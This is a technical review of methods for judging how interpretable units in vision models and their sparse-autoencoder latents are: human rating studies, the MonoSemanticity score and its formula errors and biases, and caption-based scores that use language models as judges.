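Other researchers have asked questions that avoid some of these problems. Dreyer and colleagues ran three Mechanical Turk studies on neurons from the second-to-last layer of ResNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers. Each study tested a different automatic measure of how interpretable a neuron is.

| Measure under test | What raters saw | Task | Built-in control | Results kept |
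|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two neurons | Three sets of 10 images, two of them from the same neuron | Find the odd set out | Every question has a right answer | 59 of 108 |
| Clarity | Sets of 10 images | Choose the clearer of two sets, and rate one set from "very unclear" to "very clear" | In one question per task, one set mixes images from different neurons | 74 of 90 |
| Polysemanticity | One set of 20 images | Say whether it has one theme, two, three or more, or none | In one question per task, the set comes from either a single clear neuron or a mixture of two | 85 of 108 |

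The odd-one-out task needs no rating scale, and its chance level is 33%. It splits one neuron's 20 strongest images alternately into two matching sets and takes the odd set from another neuron, so raters can do better than chance only if they recognise what the matching images have in common. A failure is harder to interpret, because the neuron may be unclear or both neurons may respond to similar things, such as dogs.

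Counting themes comes closest to asking about monosemanticity directly, and it gives an absolute answer for each unit. Dreyer and colleagues treated "one" as monosemantic, "two" and "three or more" as polysemantic, and "no common theme" as halfway between. They compared these answers with several automatic measures. The best measure splits a neuron's images into two clusters and calculates how far apart the clusters are. It predicted the human answers significantly better than the average similarity of all the images. MS is also an average similarity, so it may have the same weakness. A unit with two tight themes can have a higher average than a unit with one loose theme.

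The three computed measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. Participants identified the odd set 85.6% of the time, compared with more than 97% for image embeddings from large pretrained models. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures can be more reliable than people, but note that Mechanical Turk workers try to finish quickly.

Their exclusion rules make the human figures hard to interpret. They dropped 88 of 306 results (29%). In the odd-one-out study, they removed anyone with accuracy below 55%, which raises the average accuracy. They also removed people whose confidence did not fall as the odd set looked more similar to the others. That rule favours people whose answers follow the expected pattern, so it may raise the correlations too. It is better to exclude people using control questions that are separate from the questions that supply the results, as the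 clarity and polysemanticity studies did.

This study also paid more than the one by Pach and colleagues. Participants received $2 for about 15 minutes of work if they performed better than chance, and a bonus of up to $1.50 for high accuracy. They knew that random guessing would earn nothing.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

A stricter test is whether people can use the images they have seen to predict a unit's response to new ones. Vision researchers call this approach psychophysics, after the branch of psychology that measures perception through controlled choices. Borowski and colleagues applied it to single units in 2021. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), they showed participants synthetic images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two natural photographs activates it strongly. Such synthetic images are called feature visualizations, and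 researchers make them by adjusting pixels until the unit responds as much as possible. Participants predicted more accurately when the examples were natural photographs instead.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, scaled this test up to nine image models, including two CLIP encoders:

1. The researchers chose 84 units per model at random. They first drew a layer and then a unit within it, so that layers with many units did not dominate.
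2. Participants saw nine images that activate the unit most and nine that activate it least, along with two new photographs.
3. They chose the photograph that activates the unit more strongly and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Guessing gives 50%.
4. Each person completed at least five practice questions, then 40 real ones mixed with five obvious ones to catch people who were not paying attention.
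5. The researchers excluded anyone who failed these checks or answered too fast or too slowly, and kept recruiting until 63 people per model had passed. Each unit received answers from 30 people.

The study collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. With natural photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, and most differences between models were not significant. No model's units were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, a much older network. For every model, participants did better with natural examples than with feature visualizations.

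The 80% accuracy comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one photograph is among the strongest activators in ImageNet and the other among the weakest. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers chose photographs with less extreme activations. Raters who only compare top images never see these harder cases, so their judgements probably overstate how well people understand a unit.

The test would need different comparison images for SAE latents. Many neurons take both positive and negative values, so the images that activate them least may also share a theme. A latent in a typical vision SAE is inactive on more than 99% of images, which have nothing else in common. Random inactive images would be easy to tell from the active ones. Using inactive images that resemble the active ones, such as other grey animals for a koala latent, would make the test harder and more informative.

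Another version of the test checks whether people know which part of an image matters. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a study that showed 191 people two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different area. Using feature visualizations as a guide, they had to choose the copy that activates the unit more strongly. This design would suit latents trained on patch tokens. However, the units came from the output layer and represented named classes such as animals or objects, so people could have relied partly on common sense. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same design with data from 174 people, includes a control group that saw no visualizations. It suggests repeating the study with directions in the network's internal space instead of individual neurons, which would be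 close to testing SAE latents.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) repeats Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment with an image-similarity measure in place of the participants, because the human data covered only individual neurons and not other directions in activation space.

### How many raters and how many latents

Taking the majority of three answers hides how far the raters agreed with one another. In Pach and colleagues' study, the majority agreed with MS on 71% of the pairs with a gap of 0.2 to 0.3. This figure would be the same whether the raters were usually unanimous or often split two to one.

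In one, every pair is hard, and each rater independently chooses the higher-scoring unit with probability p. The majority of three then chooses it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

This equals 0.71 when p is about 0.64. Two raters would then give the same answer on 0.64² + 0.36² = 54% of pairs, compared with 50% if they guessed. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, would be 0.08. MS could be right about every pair, with all the disagreement coming from noise in the raters' answers. With 15 raters per pair instead of three, agreement with MS would rise to nearly 90%.

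In the other situation, the raters always agree with one another, so kappa is 1, but they disagree with MS on 29% of the pairs. Adding raters would not change that percentage, because MS is wrong about those pairs by human judgment.

As the preprint describes it, the benchmark contains only the majority answers. Its users would need the three individual answers for each pair to tell which situation is closer to the truth.

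The number of pairs also limits the conclusions. Suppose that the true agreement for gaps below 0.1 is 56%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.56 × 0.44)) / 0.06)² ≈ 540 pairs

Pach and colleagues had 126 in this range.

The best way to divide a fixed number of answers among latents depends on the purpose. For comparing two dictionaries, it is better to test more latents with fewer answers on each. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 answers on each of 84 units, or 2,520 answers per model. Suppose that average accuracy is 80% and that the true accuracies of individual units have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average for the model then has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Collecting three answers on each of 840 units would take the same number of answers and halve the standard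 error to 0.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which units happen to be in the sample.

Three answers per latent are too few to check an automatic score latent by latent. The accuracy measured for one latent would have a standard error of about 23 points, compared with 7 points for 30 answers. Some of the disagreement between people and the score would then come from sampling noise, making the score look worse than it is.

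## Scoring a feature by the similarity of its images

A dictionary of 49,152 latents is too large for people to inspect a grid of images for each one. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) replaces human raters with a judge encoder, which turns each image into a vector. A latent scores highly if the images that activate it have similar vectors. Mechanical Turk workers' judgments mostly matched MS when two units had very different scores. But the score depends on the judge encoder, on how many images activate the latent, and on how similar those images are as whole pictures.

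### From images to a score

Pach and colleagues compute MS on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which they did not use to train the SAEs. The calculation for one latent has six steps:

1. Pass each image n through the judge encoder to get a vector. The judge in most of their results is a mid-sized DINOv2 model.
2. For each pair of images n and m, compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ of their vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
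3. Pass the same images through the encoder under study and its SAE, and record the latent's activation aₙ on each image.
4. Rescale the activations so that the weakest becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1: ãₙ = (aₙ − min a) / (max a − min a).
5. Give each pair the weight rₙₘ = ãₙãₘ, which is large only if both images activate the latent strongly.
6. Take the weighted mean of the similarities, counting each pair once and never pairing an image with itself:

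MS = Σ rₙₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

Suppose a collection has five images, a latent's rescaled activations on them are 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the three active images have the pairwise similarities shown below. The other seven pairs include at least one inactive image, so their weight is 0.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
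| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.7 | | 0.94 |

The MS score is 0.94 / 1.7 = 0.55. This is a little higher than the unweighted average of the three similarities, 0.50, because the most similar pair also has the largest weight.

Pach and colleagues use all the images because latents differ in how specialised they are, so it is hard to choose one number of top-activating images that suits every latent. But weak activations can then dominate MS. Suppose a latent fires at full strength on 20 koalas and at a fifth of that strength on 300 other grey, furry things. The 190 koala pairs have a total weight of 190, the 6,000 mixed pairs add 1,200, and the 44,850 pairs of weakly activating images add 1,794. Koala pairs supply only 6% of the total weight. If the similarities are 0.8 for koala pairs, 0.3 for mixed pairs and 0.2 for the rest, MS is only 0.27.

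### The formula in the preprint

The formula above comes from the conference proceedings. The preprint of the same paper prints a different one:

MS = (1 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ rₙₘsₙₘ

N is the number of images, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. This version divides by the number of pairs instead of by their total weight, so every inactive image lowers the score. In the example it gives 2 × 0.94 / 20 = 0.094. If the same three images were the only active ones among ImageNet's 50,000, the score would be about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the proceedings formula would still give 0.55.

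The formula in the preprint cannot produce the scores reported there. With an expansion factor of 4 and K = 20, the average latent on CLIP's last layer fires on about 320 of the 50,000 images. Even if those 320 images were identical and all activated the latent at full strength, the formula would give only 0.00004. To reach 0.9, a latent would have to fire close to its maximum on nearly every image. Yet the preprint lists many scores above 0.9, and its best DINOv2 scores for CLIP are the same as those in the proceedings. Pach and colleagues probably divided by the sum of the weights all along and corrected the printed formula later. Anyone who implements the preprint formula as printed will get scores near zero for every sparse latent.

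### The floor set by the judge encoder

If a latent fired equally on every image, its MS would be the average similarity of all pairs of images in the collection. A score must exceed this baseline to be informative about the latent, and the baseline varies greatly with the image encoder used to measure similarity. In the preprint's tables it is about 0.0135 for DINOv2 and about 0.48 for a smaller CLIP model. CLIP's baseline is higher because its vectors for two unrelated photographs point in broadly similar directions, while DINOv2's are nearly perpendicular.

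A CLIP-judged score of 0.54 is therefore worse than it looks. Subtracting the floor from each score and dividing by one minus the floor makes the two scales easier to compare. The table shows these rescaled scores for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer with K = 20.

| Expansion factor | Mean MS, DINOv2 judge | Rescaled | Mean MS, CLIP judge | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
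| 4 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

With both judges, the dictionary with an expansion factor of 4 scores highest and the widest one scores lowest, so the choice of judge changes the scale much more than the order. The CLIP judge belongs to the same family as the encoder under study, so the two may make the same mistakes about which images are similar. DINOv2 is less likely to share those mistakes. The preprint's main text uses CLIP as the judge and the proceedings version uses DINOv2, so anyone comparing scores from the two versions has to check which judge produced them.

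The floor also affects the comparison between latents and neurons. Pach and colleagues report a best score of 0.01 for the neurons of every CLIP layer they tested, against 0.57 to 0.86 for the best latent of an SAE with the same number of units. On the last layer, about 90% of that SAE's latents score higher than the neurons. They take this as proof that training for sparsity separates concepts.

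Part of this gap comes from the fourth step of the calculation. A latent is usually inactive on most images, so its minimum is 0 and rescaling only divides its activations by their maximum, which cancels out of the weighted mean. A neuron typically takes positive and negative values, so rescaling puts an ordinary image near 0.5 instead of 0, and nearly every image contributes to the neuron's score. If a neuron's 100 strongest images are all koalas with a pairwise similarity of 0.8 and a rescaled activation of 1, and the other 49,900 images are at 0.5, the koala pairs supply less than 0.002% of the total weight and MS stays at 0.0135. A latent that fired only on those 100 koalas would score 0.8.

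MS can therefore show that a latent's images are more alike than random images, but a neuron's score reveals almost nothing about its strongest images. A fairer comparison would keep as many of each neuron's strongest activations as an average latent has and set the rest to zero. The tables also don't include an SAE with random weights, which would show how much of the gain comes from sparse activations alone.

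### The best latent and the average latent

The main results table in the proceedings lists only the highest MS in each dictionary. The preprint's appendix adds means, standard deviations and lowest scores. The following table combines both sources for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, with K = 20 and DINOv2 as the judge. The third column is the measured L0 divided by the width and multiplied by 50,000.

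| Expansion factor | Latents | Images per latent | Best MS | Mean MS | Worst MS | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 1,300 | 0.82 | 0.16 ± 0.17 | 0.01 | 66.8% |
| 2 | 1,536 | 650 | 0.91 | 0.20 ± 0.18 | 0.01 | 71.6% |
| 4 | 3,072 | 320 | 0.89 | 0.23 ± 0.19 | −0.03 | 74.1% |
| 8 | 6,144 | 160 | 0.93 | 0.22 ± 0.19 | −0.05 | 76.0% |
| 16 | 12,288 | 80 | 0.91 | 0.19 ± 0.19 | −0.07 | 77.6% |
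| 64 | 49,152 | 23 | 1.00 | 0.13 ± 0.16 | −0.12 | 78.2% |

The best score rises with width, apart from small reversals, and reaches 1.00. The mean rises only up to an expansion factor of 4 and then falls, and it is lower for the widest dictionary than for the narrowest. The best scores alone would therefore suggest that wider is better, even though the average latent gets worse over most of the range. The proceedings describe the decline in the text and show it in a plot of all the scores, but their summary of contributions states that wider and sparser latents lead to better scores.

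The maximum is also a poor statistic for comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because the best of 49,152 scores will usually be higher than the best of 768 even if both sets come from the same distribution. The scores seem to be skewed, too. In the widest dictionary, their standard deviation is larger than their mean, and they can hardly go below zero, so most latents must score near zero and a minority far above it. The median score, or the share of latents that score above a fixed value, would describe such a dictionary better than its maximum.

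The difference between the best and mean scores is even clearer across layers. The next table uses an expansion factor of 4 and DINOv2 as the judge, and lists the BatchTopK score before the Matryoshka score.

| CLIP layer | Best MS | Mean MS |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| 17 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.08 / 0.11 |
| 22 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.20 / 0.22 |
| Last (projection) | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.19 / 0.23 |

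The Matryoshka SAE on layer 11 has the highest-scoring latent in the table, at 0.95, but its mean score is only 0.05. The mean also rises with depth with the CLIP judge and in SAEs on SigLIP. Later layers may have more monosemantic latents. The rise may equally come from the judge, because a latent in a middle layer could respond consistently to an edge pattern or a colour that barely affects the similarity between two whole photographs. MS cannot distinguish these explanations.

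Matryoshka SAEs have higher mean scores than BatchTopK SAEs at most widths, by 0.04 on the last layer at an expansion factor of 4. Each dictionary has thousands of latents, so chance differences between latents can't explain a gap of that size, although a second training run might change it. At an expansion factor of 64, both types average 0.13 on the last layer, and on layer 23 the Matryoshka SAE scores lower, at 0.12 against 0.17. Matryoshka SAEs also have somewhat worse reconstruction, with R² on the last layer about 3 points lower at expansion factors of 1 to 4 and about 1 point lower at 16 and 64.

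For other encoders, the proceedings give only the score of the highest-scoring latent in each Matryoshka SAE. At an expansion factor of 4, these scores are 0.92 for WebSSL, which was trained on images without text, and 0.88 for SigLIP and 0.85 for AIMv2, which were both trained on images and text. Each SAE therefore has at least one latent with very similar images, but given the layer 11 results, these scores are a poor guide to the rest of each dictionary.

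Pach and colleagues point out that the number of latents above any given score keeps growing with width, even as their share shrinks. This would matter to someone who wants a long list of clear concepts and can discard the other latents. However, MS is computed separately for each latent, so ten copies of one koala latent would count as ten successes. To check for copies, Pach and colleagues compared the 16 top-activating training images of every pair of latents in the SAE with an expansion factor of 16. Only about 16,000 of 75 million pairs (0.02%) shared any image, and only 20 pairs shared more than half of their combined images. This is good evidence against exact copies but weaker evidence against near copies. ImageNet has up to about 1,300 training images per class, so two latents that both stood for koalas but ranked the photographs differently could easily have no top image in common.

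### How a rare latent can reach 1.00

At an expansion factor of 64, the best latent scores 1.00 in both SAE types and on all five CLIP layers that Pach and colleagues tested. A latent can get a perfect score without representing an especially clear concept. If it fires on only two of the 50,000 images, they form a single pair whose weight cancels, so MS equals their similarity, however weakly they activate the latent. Two nearly identical photographs, such as consecutive shots of one scene, would give a score of about 1.00. Such a latent is more likely in a wide dictionary. The average latent on the last layer fires on about 23 validation images, and since latents differ greatly in how often they fire, some will fire on two or three.

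The lowest scores support this explanation. MS can also be written without pairs. Let eₙ be the judge's vector for image n, scaled to length 1. Then

MS = (‖Σ ãₙeₙ‖² − Σ ãₙ²) / ((Σ ãₙ)² − Σ ãₙ²)

This form needs one pass over 50,000 images instead of about 1.25 billion pairs for each latent. It also sets a lower limit, because the squared length in the numerator cannot be negative. For a latent that fires equally strongly on m images, the limit is

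MS ≥ −1 / (m − 1)

A latent that fires equally strongly on 100 images cannot score below about −0.01. The worst latent of the widest Matryoshka SAE on the last layer scores −0.12, which is impossible with ten or more equally strong images. It may fire on more images if the strengths are unequal, but a few must still dominate. Some latents in the wide dictionaries therefore get their scores from only a few images. In the preprint, the worst scores fall and the best scores rise as width increases. An average over a few pairs varies more than an average over many, which widens the range of scores at both ends.

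The score is undefined for a latent that fires on one image or none, because its numerator and denominator are both zero. The lowest score in several of the narrower dictionaries is 0.01 rather than 0, so those dictionaries either had no such latents or did not count them as zeros. A study of wide dictionaries should report how many images each score is based on. It could also count a latent as the best only if it fires on a minimum number of images, such as 16.

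### The effect of K

Pach and colleagues also varied K in Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, again with DINOv2 as the judge.

| K | Measured L0 | R² | Images per latent | Best MS | Mean MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 31.3% | 60 | 0.90 | 0.37 ± 0.20 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 60.6% | 640 | 0.79 | 0.19 ± 0.16 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 66.8% | 1,300 | 0.82 | 0.16 ± 0.17 |
| 50 | 50.1 | 74.9% | 3,300 | 0.69 | 0.07 ± 0.08 |

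The caption in the preprint gives an expansion factor of 16, but the factor appears to have been 1. The row for K = 20 has the same R², L0, and best, worst and mean MS as the SAE with a factor of 1 in the other tables, whereas the SAE with a factor of 16 had an R² of 77.6% and a mean MS of 0.19. A figure caption for the same experiment elsewhere in the preprint also gives a factor of 1. The column of images per latent therefore assumes 768 latents. With 12,288 latents, each value would be 16 times smaller.

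The mean score falls by a factor of five between K = 1 and K = 50, while R² more than doubles. Pach and colleagues chose K = 20 as a compromise. With CLIP as the judge, the mean also falls, from 0.70 at K = 1 to 0.53 at K = 50. After correction for the floor, these means are about 0.42 and 0.09, close to the DINOv2 scores of 0.36 and 0.06.

Fewer images per latent can't be the whole reason for the higher scores at low K. The SAE with K = 1 and 768 latents and the SAE with K = 20 and 12,288 latents have similar densities, about 60 and 80 images per latent, but their mean scores are 0.37 and 0.19. They differ in how many latents share each image. At K = 1, the SAE sorts the images into groups by assigning each one to about one latent, and images in the same group tend to look alike overall. At K = 20, each latent accounts for only one part of an image's activation vector. One latent may track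 the animal, another the snow behind it, and a third the close-up framing. Images that share snow need not be similar in any other way.

A high mean MS at low K is hard to interpret. MS is highest where each latent summarises whole images, so an SAE may score lower because it separates an image into several concepts. The SAE with K = 1 leaves more than two thirds of the variance unexplained, so its clear latents describe only a small part of what the encoder represents.

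### Broad and abstract concepts

A latent for koala close-ups and a latent for animals can both be monosemantic, but the animal latent's images will differ far more from one another. An experiment in the preprint shows how large this effect is. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with an expansion factor of 2 on photographs from iNaturalist, a collection that places each picture in the tree of species. They set the sizes of the nested groups to 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. The smallest group has to reconstruct the images by itself, which pushes its latents towards broad concepts.

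To check how broad the concepts were, they took each latent's 16 top-activating images and, for each pair, found the depth in the tree of the two species' closest common ancestor. A depth of 2 means the species share a phylum, and a depth of 4 means they share an order.

| Group | Average depth | Mean MS | Best MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 latents | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Up to 16 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
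| Up to 69 | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Up to 359 | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Up to 1,536 | 4.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The mean score of the last group is four times that of the first. Pach and colleagues reasonably conclude that the last group contains the most specialised latents. If the scores measured monosemanticity, the broad latents would be less monosemantic, but the experiment provides no evidence that they are. A latent that responded only to birds would also score low, because a hummingbird and an ostrich look very different. The match with the species tree is also loose, because the depths don't rise steadily and the first group has only three latents.

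Abstract concepts are harder still for MS. The Brazil latent from Stevens and colleagues would probably get a low score. A latent for stripes would activate on zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings. Such latents would score highly only if the judge grouped images by the relevant property, and no single judge does this for every property. A low MS can mean that a latent is polysemantic, that its concept is broad, or that the judge does not capture what the images have in common.

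A latent with a high score can still have a broad effect on a model's output. Pach and colleagues used their SAEs to steer LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images, by raising the activation of a single latent. They report that a latent for golden retrievers could bring up any dog-related output, and suggest that the SAE separates finer categories than the chatbot can use. MS depends only on the images that activate a latent, so it cannot detect how broadly the latent affects the output.

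### Two concepts in one latent

Averaging can also hide the fault that MS is meant to find. Suppose that a latent responds to two unrelated concepts, that pairs within either concept have similarity w and mixed pairs have similarity c, and that the smaller concept supplies a share q of the total activation. For a latent with many active images,

MS ≈ (1 − 2q(1 − q))w + 2q(1 − q)c

With w = 0.9 and c = 0.01, a latent that splits its activation evenly between two very tight concepts with nothing in common scores 0.46. This is more than one standard deviation above the mean of the last-layer Matryoshka SAE with an expansion factor of 4, so a plainly polysemantic latent would rank well above average in that dictionary. If the second concept supplies a tenth of the activation, the score is 0.74, and at 2% it is 0.87, barely below the 0.90 of a pure latent.

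Such lopsided units exist in language models. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, describes a neuron in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 small whose main behaviour outnumbered a second one by almost 50 to 1 among the texts that strongly activated it. His method also measures distances between vectors, but then clusters the texts. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 texts that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum, and merged them into clusters until the remaining clusters were too far apart to merge. He proposed the number of clusters, the average distance and the largest distance as measures of polysemanticity. The number of clusters and the largest distance can reveal a small second theme that the average hides. Dreyer and colleagues' two-cluster measure applies a similar idea to images.

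Foote also avoids the separate judge. He embeds each text by multiplying the vector that enters the neuron, entry by entry, by the neuron's input weights. In SAE notation, this would be (v − b) ⊙ w, where w is the latent's row of W and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The entries of this vector sum to the latent's activation before the function σ, so the embedding keeps the parts of v that made the latent fire and gives less weight to the rest. Compared with the unmultiplied vectors, this reduced the typical distance within a cluster from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73.

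Comparing images by embeddings built from the model's own activations could help with features such as stripes or snow, since the rest of the photograph would matter less. But the score would no longer be an independent check on the model. If CLIP confuses two unrelated things, an embedding built from its activations will tend to place them together, while DINOv2 might separate them. Foote prefers the model's own vectors because an outside encoder can impose groupings that the model does not use. The choice depends on whether the researcher wants to know which images the model groups together or which ones a different system, or a person, would.

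In a small trial, Foote also added a penalty to the training loss for latents that respond to dissimilar inputs. He trained SAEs with 512 latents on a 64-neuron layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, with and without the penalty. The penalty made latents more monosemantic by his measure and left far fewer dead. But the share of latents active per input rose from 2.4% to 9.1%, the reconstruction error rose from 0.33 to 0.55, and replacing the layer with the SAE's output lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.5. An SAE trained on a similarity score can improve that score while describing the network less accurately, so a rise in similarity should be read alongside R² and L0.

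## Using captioning and multimodal models as judges

The MonoSemanticity score tends to be low for concepts such as stripes or Brazil. A language model can describe such concepts and test the descriptions on new images, but it needs access to the images. A captioning model can describe each image, or each part of it, and the language model can then judge from the captions alone. Alternatively, a multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can look at the images directly.

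### Summarising captions

Researchers first used captions to describe neurons. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) collected the images that most strongly activated a neuron, added crops of the regions where it was active, and captioned each picture with BLIP, an image-to-text model. GPT-3.5 read the captions and proposed five candidate concepts. The researchers then generated ten images of each candidate, ran them through the network and scored the candidate mainly by how strongly its images activated the neuron. Testing on new images guards against labels for something the top images happen to share but that is unrelated to the neuron. In a crowdsourced comparison, people chose these labels as the best more than twice as often as those of the strongest earlier method.

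Multimodal models can now look at images directly, but some researchers still prefer captions. *BrainExplore* (2025), which searches for interpretable patterns in recordings of human brain activity, found that multimodal models often struggled to work out what several images have in common and gave wrong or overly general answers. It therefore used one model to caption 16 images individually and a language model to propose 3 to 12 hypotheses that fitted at least half of the captions.

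### An autointerpretability score for images

Chiaburu and colleagues used captions to adapt the autointerpretability score (AIS) to images. The images are 224 pixels wide, and the SAEs read patch tokens. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid of cells, each 56 pixels wide. LLaVA 1.5, an open multimodal model, describes the texture, shapes and colours in each cell in at most 100 tokens.
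2. Average the latent's activations over the patch tokens in each cell and convert them to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the latent's maximum.
3. Find the ten images with the highest average activation. Give the captions and activations for five of them, 80 cells in all, to an explainer from Google's open Gemma family, which states the common concept in one sentence.
4. Give this sentence to a simulator, which is the same Gemma model, with the captions of the other five top images and five random images. It predicts the activation of each of the 160 cells.
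5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 160 predictions and the true values.

In one example, the explainer described a latent as responding to green vegetation, and the simulator reached a correlation of 0.76, although it predicted 8 or 9 on several cells where the true value was 5. The correlation barely penalises this because it depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their overall level.

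Each SAE has 12,288 latents, but the researchers scored only 200 of them. They dropped latents that fired on 320 cells or fewer, ranked the rest by average activation over the whole collection, and kept the top 200. The mean AIS of a dictionary therefore covers only the most active 1.6% of its latents. The ranking also favours latents that fire across large areas, such as sky or foliage, over latents for small details.

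### Scores by SAE type and encoder

Chiaburu and colleagues trained ReLU, TopK and matching pursuit SAEs on three encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) chooses its latents one at a time over 100 steps, each time taking the latent whose direction best fits the part of the activation vector that it has not yet reconstructed. The images came from CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Caltech 101, a collection of object photographs.

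| SAE type | Density | Encoder | CUB | ImageNet subset | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | DINOv2 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| ReLU | 50% | ViT | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| ReLU | 50% | SigLIP | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 20% | DINOv2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| TopK | 20% | ViT | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 20% | SigLIP | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| MP-SAE | 0.8% | DINOv2 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
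| MP-SAE | 0.8% | ViT | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| MP-SAE | 0.8% | SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

MP-SAEs score 0.35 on average over the nine settings, compared with 0.26 for ReLU SAEs and 0.08 for TopK SAEs. Among the encoders, SigLIP has the highest average with ReLU SAEs, and DINOv2 has the highest with MP-SAEs and TopK SAEs.

The table confounds the type of SAE with its sparsity, so the low TopK scores do not show that TopK SAEs are hard to interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues set K to a fifth of the latents, so about 2,460 are active at each patch token, compared with 20 per image in the SAEs of Pach and colleagues. In the ReLU SAEs in the table, about half of the latents are active at each token. Only the MP-SAEs are about as sparse as most published vision SAEs. A fair comparison would hold L0 fixed.

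The means also hide some failures. For the TopK SAE on ViT and CUB, the mean AIS is 0.02 and the median is close to zero, but 43% of the latents have a correlation significantly different from zero, which with 160 cells means beyond about ±0.16. Since the mean and median are still near zero, a large share of these correlations must be negative. For those latents, the simulator tends to predict high activations where the true ones are low.

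In the final layer of DINOv2 on CUB, latents of the ReLU SAE scored 0.35 and neurons 0.28. The comparison is much weaker in earlier layers, where most neurons dropped out because both their true and predicted activations were zero in every cell. Only 19 of 200 neurons remained in layer 2, 33 in layer 5 and 73 in layer 8. A few extreme values probably stretched the scale so far that everything else rounded to zero. The neurons had a higher MonoSemanticity score than the latents, but the researchers computed that score with the faulty formula from Pach and colleagues' preprint.

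### The size of the judge and the shuffled-caption control

To test how much the scores depend on the judge, Chiaburu and colleagues rescored the top 100 latents of the ReLU SAE on DINOv2 and CUB with six Gemma models.

| Explainer and simulator | Parameters | Mean AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 2 billion | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 billion | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.33 |
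| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4, with shuffled captions | 12 billion | −0.01 |

Changing only the judge changes the score by 0.15, more than the average gap of 0.09 between MP-SAEs and ReLU SAEs, so two AIS values are comparable only if they come from the same judge. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the score stops rising at about 4 billion parameters. The captions may limit the score, since a better language model cannot recover details that the captioner left out, or these latents may have no simple description for a better model to find. The sweep cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers used the same captioner throughout.

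For the control in the last row, they shuffled the captions among the cells. The score fell to about zero, so it depends on what the captions contain. However, the control does not show that the explanations are specific to their latents. Nearly every CUB photograph shows a bird against a background, and shuffling also breaks the link between the captions and that division, so an explanation that only separated birds from background would pass too.

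### The survey

Chiaburu and colleagues also asked people to act as explainer and simulator for two latents of the MP-SAE trained on DINOv2 and CUB, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants saw five top images with the activations printed on the cells and described the concept. They then rated the cells of ten more images, five top and five random, as low, medium or high. The task took 25 minutes on average. The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants because their explanations were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know".

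They compared the model's scores with people's scores image by image. They excluded six of the 20 test images because the latent did not activate in any cell, which leaves the correlation undefined. On the other 14, the model's score and the average human score had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The table shows the results for each latent.

| Latent | Model's AIS | Mean human AIS |
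|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 ± 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 ± 0.31 |

The survey suggests that translating images into captions did not put the model at a disadvantage on these two latents. Both represent large, clearly visible parts of the background, which suit a coarse grid and short captions. Of the six images with no activation, the model correctly predicted four, and 7 of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of them.

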